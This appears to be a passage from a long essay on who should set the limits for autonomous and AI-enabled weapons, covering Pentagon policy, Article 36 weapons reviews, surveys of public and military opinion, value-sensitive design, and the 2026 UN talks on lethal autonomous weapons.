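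The requirement for human judgement is in the directive, which Hegseth's January memo neither amends nor cancels. The texts therefore don't support the claim in Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement. OpenAI's agreement, seven weeks after the memo, cited the 2023 version of the directive as current policy. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still discussing how the Pentagon should update its definitions.

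The memo mainly changed what suppliers may demand. Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" term and told officials to use models without usage policies that restrict lawful military work. He also told them to bring existing AI guidance into line with the memo, and created a board that can waive requirements Congress has not put into statute, such as the directive. Human Rights Watch was therefore wrong about what the memo did, but had reason to worry about how officials might use it. Officials could not quietly repeal the directive, because a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing it.

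### What a weapons reviewer can see

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States never joined the protocol but has required legal reviews of its weapons since the 1970s. Reviewers are usually lawyers in the state's own armed forces or defence ministry. The state need not publish their conclusions, and no international body checks them.

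A reviewer of a new rifle bullet can study the wounds it causes and leave the choice of target to the soldier. An autonomous weapon's software makes part of that choice, so the reviewer must also ask whether its rules would lead the weapon to attack civilians in the conditions where it will be used.

A weapon with written rules, such as those in Arkin's ethical governor, would be fairly easy to review. A lawyer could read the constraints and compare them with the treaties, but would also have to ask for the distances, which the governor stores in another part of the program. After the review, officers would also load new rules of engagement for each mission.

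A language model has no such list to read. According to Lin's order, testers evaluate a new Claude model by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Like any test on a sample of cases, they can miss a rare fault. If a model mistook a surrendering soldier for an attacker in one realistic situation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 independent situations would miss the fault about nine times out of ten.

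The trained model does have one advantage for a reviewer. To change a deployed Claude model, Anthropic has to replace it with a new one, so everybody knows when to test again. An officer can change a threshold in a rule-based weapon in seconds, and Article 36 gives no guidance on how large a change makes a weapon new.

Reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions, such as using it only at sea or for no more than six hours at a time. They are then setting limits themselves, and those limits protect people only if the commander knows about them. A supplier's contract doesn't help much here, because forbidding a weapon's use in a contract doesn't change how the weapon behaves.

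### Britain's debate about who chooses targets

Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 applies to it directly. The policy it published in 2022 opposes weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate" human involvement. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (June 2026) reported that defence officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets. One official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

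That is a weak reason, because Britain has to obey IHL whether or not its enemies do. A better one comes from Ukraine, where drones are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators. If a person had to choose every target, jamming could make such a drone useless. But this argument supports an exception for jammed drones in areas without civilians, which officials could make while keeping the general rule. Ministers could make either change without a vote in Parliament, because the requirement is a policy, not a statute.

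### Three claims to authority

A company can claim a say in the limits because it knows its product and bears some responsibility for what the product does. Anthropic trained Claude and has studied how it fails, and many people would partly blame Anthropic if Claude helped to kill the wrong person. An engineer who knows that a bridge can't carry tanks shouldn't certify it for tanks, however good the army's reason for crossing. But nobody elected Anthropic's executives, they can't see how the Pentagon uses their product, and they may change its terms to win a contract. If every army depended on one company's model, that company could write rules of engagement for all of them, though the Pentagon had other suppliers besides Anthropic. Anthropic's knowledge gave it good grounds for warning the Pentagon and declining a sale, but not for ruling on particular operations.

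Commanders may lose troops if a weapon fails or a model refuses to help, and courts can convict them over subordinates' crimes that they should have prevented or punished. They also know the conditions of use better than a supplier does. However, an army has a reason to prefer loose limits, because strict ones can endanger its own troops, while the people who die when a limit is too loose are often civilians on the other side. Matthias objected to the governor on similar grounds.

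Members of the armed forces do not all want what the Pentagon's political leaders demanded, either. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A top American special operations officer quoted by Semafor called on troops to make sure that AI-guided weapons strike only where people intend.

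Trump and Hegseth appealed to their mandate. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". In a democracy, a mandate gives the best claim to decide what an army may do, since voters can remove a president but not a company's board. A company that dislikes the policy can argue against it in public. Lin's finding matters partly because a mandate is weaker if officials punish those who criticise how they use it.

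The mandate also supports less than Hegseth claimed. Voters elected a president, but no legislature has voted on how certain a weapon must be before it fires, and the nearest thing to a rule is a directive that Hegseth's own department can rewrite. Hegseth has himself brought technology executives into military policy. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) describes Project Meridian, which he set up in September to recommend future military capabilities. Its leaders include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril. They can only advise, but they do so in private, whereas Anthropic argued for its two restrictions in public.

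Congress could settle some of this by writing limits into law, which would bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers and outlast any one defence secretary. The people whom an American weapon is most likely to hit would still have no say in those limits, because they can't vote in American elections.

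## The claims of the public, other states and civilians at risk

A family living next door to a likely target can't vote in the country that programs the weapon, but it has more to lose from a loose threshold than almost any voter there. In political theory, the all-affected principle holds that people should have some say in decisions that affect their interests. Applied to autonomous weapons, it would give people outside the armed force a claim to some say in the weapons' constraints and numerical thresholds.

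### The argument from exposure to risk

If a company wanted to build a chemical plant beside a town, most people would expect a public hearing, because the residents would live with the danger while the shareholders took the profit. Villagers near a front line may be worse off than those residents, who would at least get some jobs from the plant.

In the formula for a weapon's certainty threshold, $C/(C+S)$, $C$ is the harm of shooting a civilian and $S$ is the harm of letting an attacker through. In a foreign village, $C$ falls on the villagers and much of $S$ falls on the army, but the army alone decides how the two compare. An officer who counts them equally gets a threshold of 0.5, and a villager who thinks $C$ is nine times as bad gets 0.9. The villager might not want 0.999, because an attacker who gets through may go on to shell the village market.

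How convincing the argument is depends on what "a say" means. A veto would be absurd, since no country could defend itself if people on the other side could forbid it to shoot. A right to be heard before the rule is set, and to be given reasons for it afterwards, is much easier to justify.

One objection to consulting the civilians at risk is that many of them are on the enemy's side. They may hope the army loses, and could demand a threshold so high that the weapon never fires. That is a good reason not to give them a vote, but the army can still listen to them without doing everything they ask. They have a stake in the answer, and IHL protects civilians whichever side they support.

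Formalisation makes it easier to consult civilians at risk, because designers write rules months or years before a strike, whereas a soldier deciding on the spot has no time to ask a village. Secrecy is a harder problem than time, because asking the people of one valley about thresholds would show the enemy where the army was going. Designers could instead ask refugees, survivors of earlier wars, or their own country's citizens who live under attack.

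Civilians would also disagree with one another, and averaging their answers would cause the same trouble as averaging officers' answers. But some of what they know is factual. In July 2002 an American gunship attacked villages in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. Afghan officials said that wedding guests there had been firing into the air, and counted 48 dead. The Americans said that their aircraft had come under anti-aircraft fire. Whichever account is right, a local could have told a designer that gunfire at night sometimes comes from a wedding. Anyone writing a target profile needs to know that, even if they think villagers have no right to a say.

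The political scientist Janina Dill's 2019 article on Afghan civilians' attitudes to wartime harm draws on 87 semi-structured interviews with victims of attacks by the American-led coalition. Those who believed that the harm was unintended and the attack necessary tended to see the attack as more legitimate and to blame the coalition less or not at all. Interviewees also thought that, in principle, only a worthwhile war aim could justify civilian deaths. The legal test of proportionality, which concerns the particular attack and not the war aim, meant little to them.

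Eighty-seven interviews can't represent a country, and these people were judging attacks by soldiers and pilots. Still, the result suggests that a better casualty limit might not satisfy the people living under it. Armies have put the most effort into quantifying the part of the law that these victims cared about least. It is unclear what the victims would count as "unintended" if a weapon had chosen its own target.

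### What soldiers and the public say

The project that produced Arkin's ethical governor also funded a survey. In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin report the answers of 430 people who completed it online in 2007. Of these, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some overlap. The other 116 were counted as the general public. Most respondents had asked to take part after seeing an announcement in a magazine, at a conference or online, so they were not a random sample.

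Survey respondents said whether it was acceptable to use a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control or an autonomous robot in various roles and situations. The table first shows the share who agreed or strongly agreed, averaged over four situations that involved taking human life, and then the answers to three other questions.

| Answer | Public | Military | Policymakers | Roboticists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
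| Using a human soldier is acceptable | 64% | 79% | 81% | 65% |
| Using a robot under a soldier's control is acceptable | 49% | 70% | 71% | 54% |
| Using an autonomous robot is acceptable | 25% | 44% | 45% | 31% |
| Robots should meet higher ethical standards than soldiers | 70% | 58% | 62% | 67% |
| A robot may refuse an unethical order | 66% | 60% | 49% | 56% |
| Risk to civilians is a significant concern | 67% | 58% | 74% | 69% |

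People with military experience were much more willing than the public to accept an autonomous robot, but they were also more willing to accept a human soldier. Replacing the soldier with an autonomous robot reduced support by 35 points among the military and 39 among the public, so the two groups disagreed mainly about killing in war and disliked autonomy about equally. The groups differed little over whether a robot may refuse an unethical order, though policymakers were the least willing to allow it.

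The wording of the questions limits what a designer can learn from these answers. Respondents had to assume that the robots followed the same laws of war as soldiers, and one set of questions described the autonomous robot as "operating under the same rules of engagement as for a human soldier". They were therefore judging robots for which somebody had already translated the rules successfully. A respondent who trusted the law but not the engineer who chose the distances had no way to show it. The sample may also lean towards acceptance. Of the 87 people whose answers were too incomplete to use, 43 per cent stopped where these questions began, and Moshkina and Arkin suspect that the subject made them uncomfortable.

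When an autonomous robot killed by mistake, 71 per cent of respondents thought its designer bore significant responsibility, compared with about 40 per cent when a soldier controlled the robot. Among respondents with military experience, 72 per cent blamed the designer of the autonomous robot and 71 per cent blamed senior commanders.

In late 2020 the polling company Ipsos surveyed people in far more countries, 28 in all, for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It told them that the United Nations was reviewing weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention, and asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. Sixty-one per cent were opposed and 21 per cent in favour. Two-thirds of the opponents said that such weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. The poll was taken before the war in Ukraine made armed drones a familiar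 sight.

In 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz showed in two experiments with Americans that such answers change easily with the circumstances described in the question. Support for developing autonomous weapons rose if other countries or armed groups were developing them, and people became much more willing to use them if that would protect American troops. The Ipsos question mentioned neither circumstance. Someone can consistently oppose these weapons in general but accept them to save soldiers, and a single percentage can't show that view.

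Polls have some legal relevance because of the Martens clause, a passage in several treaties on war. Under the clause, people in cases that no treaty rule covers are still protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Campaigners cite polls as evidence of that conscience. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can forbid a weapon by itself, and opinions that change when a sentence of context is added are weak evidence of a settled conscience. Even a firm majority against these weapons would not help a programmer decide where to set a threshold.

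### From values to a specification

Value-sensitive design is a method for turning people's opinions into engineering requirements. Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington developed it from the 1990s onwards. Designers identify who has a stake in a system and which values are involved, ask those people what they think, and study how technical choices help or harm each value. They return to these tasks as the design changes. The stakeholders include people who are affected by the system but never use it, called "indirect stakeholders". For a weapon, these would include villagers living where it is used.

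Ilse Verdiesen, a Dutch army officer and researcher at Delft University of Technology, applied this method to autonomous weapons. She compared how military and civilian staff of the Dutch defence ministry judged an autonomous weapon and a human-operated drone. The staff were more anxious about the autonomous weapon and thought it showed less respect for the dignity of human life, which suggests that concern about dignity isn't confined to campaigners.

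A designer would then have to turn dignity into something testable. Researchers at Delft often do this in steps, from value to norm to requirement. For dignity, the norm might be that a person should consider each human target, and the requirement might be that the weapon show an operator an image and wait for approval. Each step makes the idea more precise, but other people could reason differently. They might conclude that dignity forbids machines to target people at all, in which case no approval screen would be good enough.

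The method doesn't settle what to do when values conflict. For example, waiting for approval respects dignity, but it may get soldiers killed if the enemy is jamming the radio link. The method also doesn't specify how long the weapon should wait or require an army to build what the stakeholders asked for. The answers depend on who is invited to take part. Verdiesen's respondents all worked for a defence ministry, so her study can't show what the people most exposed to such weapons would want.

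### What the experts agreed in September 2026

Civilians at risk also have governments, which can use treaties to constrain each other's weapons. A state that agrees to a rule in peacetime doesn't know exactly whom it will fight, or whether drones will be used against its own people. This uncertainty partly answers the objection that the people at risk are enemies. But a country with a large drone industry expects to use these weapons more than to suffer them, and a country without one expects the reverse.

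The expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons finished three years of work on 4 September 2026. In a briefing, the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the Dutch delegation read out the group's instructions to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". States could therefore discuss what the rules should say before deciding whether they would be binding. An automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records the chair's summary of the result. The table sets his summary beside the decisions that would remain.

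| Subject | What the agreed elements would fix for everyone | What each armed force would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians | IHL applies, including its prohibitions | What sensor evidence marks someone as a civilian, and how certain the weapon must be |
| Civilian harm | Proportionality applies, as part of IHL | How many deaths are excessive |
| Human role | Control and human judgement must ensure that the weapon complies with the law | Much of how closely, and at what stage, a person controls it |
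| Predicting effects | People must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects | How accurate the prediction must be |

The right-hand column contains most of the translation and nearly all the numbers. Some states want to keep it that way. Russia told the meeting that states should choose the "specific forms and methods" of human control for themselves. According to the United Nations transcript of the September session, Türkiye said that the text should not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that no state should have to share source code or training data. Without that code and data, other governments would have trouble checking how a state had translated the rules.

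An earlier version of the text was stronger. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes that removed references to ethical considerations, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The changes also narrowed the scope from all international law to IHL. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that some participants had already complained in January about missing language on predictability and reliability. Engineers translate the norms and choose default values during design and development, so removing that reference weakens the text where it could have helped most with this problem. The chair said, however, that measures to reduce risk still cover various stages of a weapon's life.

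An earlier draft also shows that a general prohibition may rule out few weapons. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) would have barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that "cannot be used in compliance with IHL", apart from a few for training and developing countermeasures. But almost any weapon can be used lawfully somewhere. One that can't tell a farmer from a fighter might be lawful against tanks in an empty desert, and the rule would let a state build it and trust commanders to use it only there.

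The agreed description of an autonomous weapon covers any mix of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find and kill a target without an operator's intervention. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that in a network of sensors and launchers, the components that make up "the weapon" may change from one attack to the next. A sensor might then need legal review as part of a weapon merely because it could supply data for such an attack. If he is right, the rules for choosing whom to kill could be spread across software from several suppliers, none of whom thought they were building a weapon.

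The ICRC wants a treaty that would leave less to each army's judgement. It would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A ban on targeting people would spare programmers some of their hardest problems, such as recognising a surrender or working out why a civilian is carrying weapons. But vehicles and buildings have people in them, so somebody would still have to decide how many passengers' deaths are acceptable when destroying a truck.

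### The review conference and the General Assembly

The parties to the convention met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules. Austria had argued at the preparatory meeting that more discussion would settle nothing, and that without legal clarity each country would interpret the law in its own way. France, Germany and Italy were among at least 50 states calling for a strict timetable for binding rules, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol to be added to the convention. Ukraine uses armed drones every day and has them used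 against it, so its position is evidence against the idea that only countries without such weapons want rules for them.

Russia held that existing law is enough. It told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that these weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States proposed taking five years to draft non-binding guidelines, and Israel also opposed binding rules. Türkiye had said in September that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. China and Britain took less definite positions. China supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone, and Britain asked for one with broad support.

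After negotiations that ran past four in the morning on 21 November, the conference gave the experts two more years to produce an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses a weaker verb. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives it as "develop", and an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner gives it as "elaborate". Russian procedural objections had already forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

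The voting rule contributed a lot to this outcome. Human Rights Watch reports that by September, 70 of the convention's 128 parties, about 55 per cent, supported negotiations. A majority was not enough because the convention works by consensus, which lets a single state block a decision. This protects states that expect to use these weapons much more than civilians likely to be near them. Consensus can still be defended on practical grounds, because the main military powers are more likely to follow a rule they have accepted than one they voted against. The same procedure produced a ban on blinding lasers in 1995.

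The UN General Assembly offers a way around the veto because it decides by majority and every UN member state has a vote. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for Resolution 79/62, which set up consultations in New York open to countries outside the convention. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in its disarmament committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. The Assembly can't make law by resolution, but a majority could use it to start treaty talks without the states that object.

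Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines lost patience with the consensus process in the 1990s and wrote the Ottawa Convention outside it. The United States never joined, though WGCU notes that it eventually stopped laying such mines and reduced its stocks. The treaty is now a less encouraging precedent than it was, because in 2024 the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and in 2025 five members that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving.
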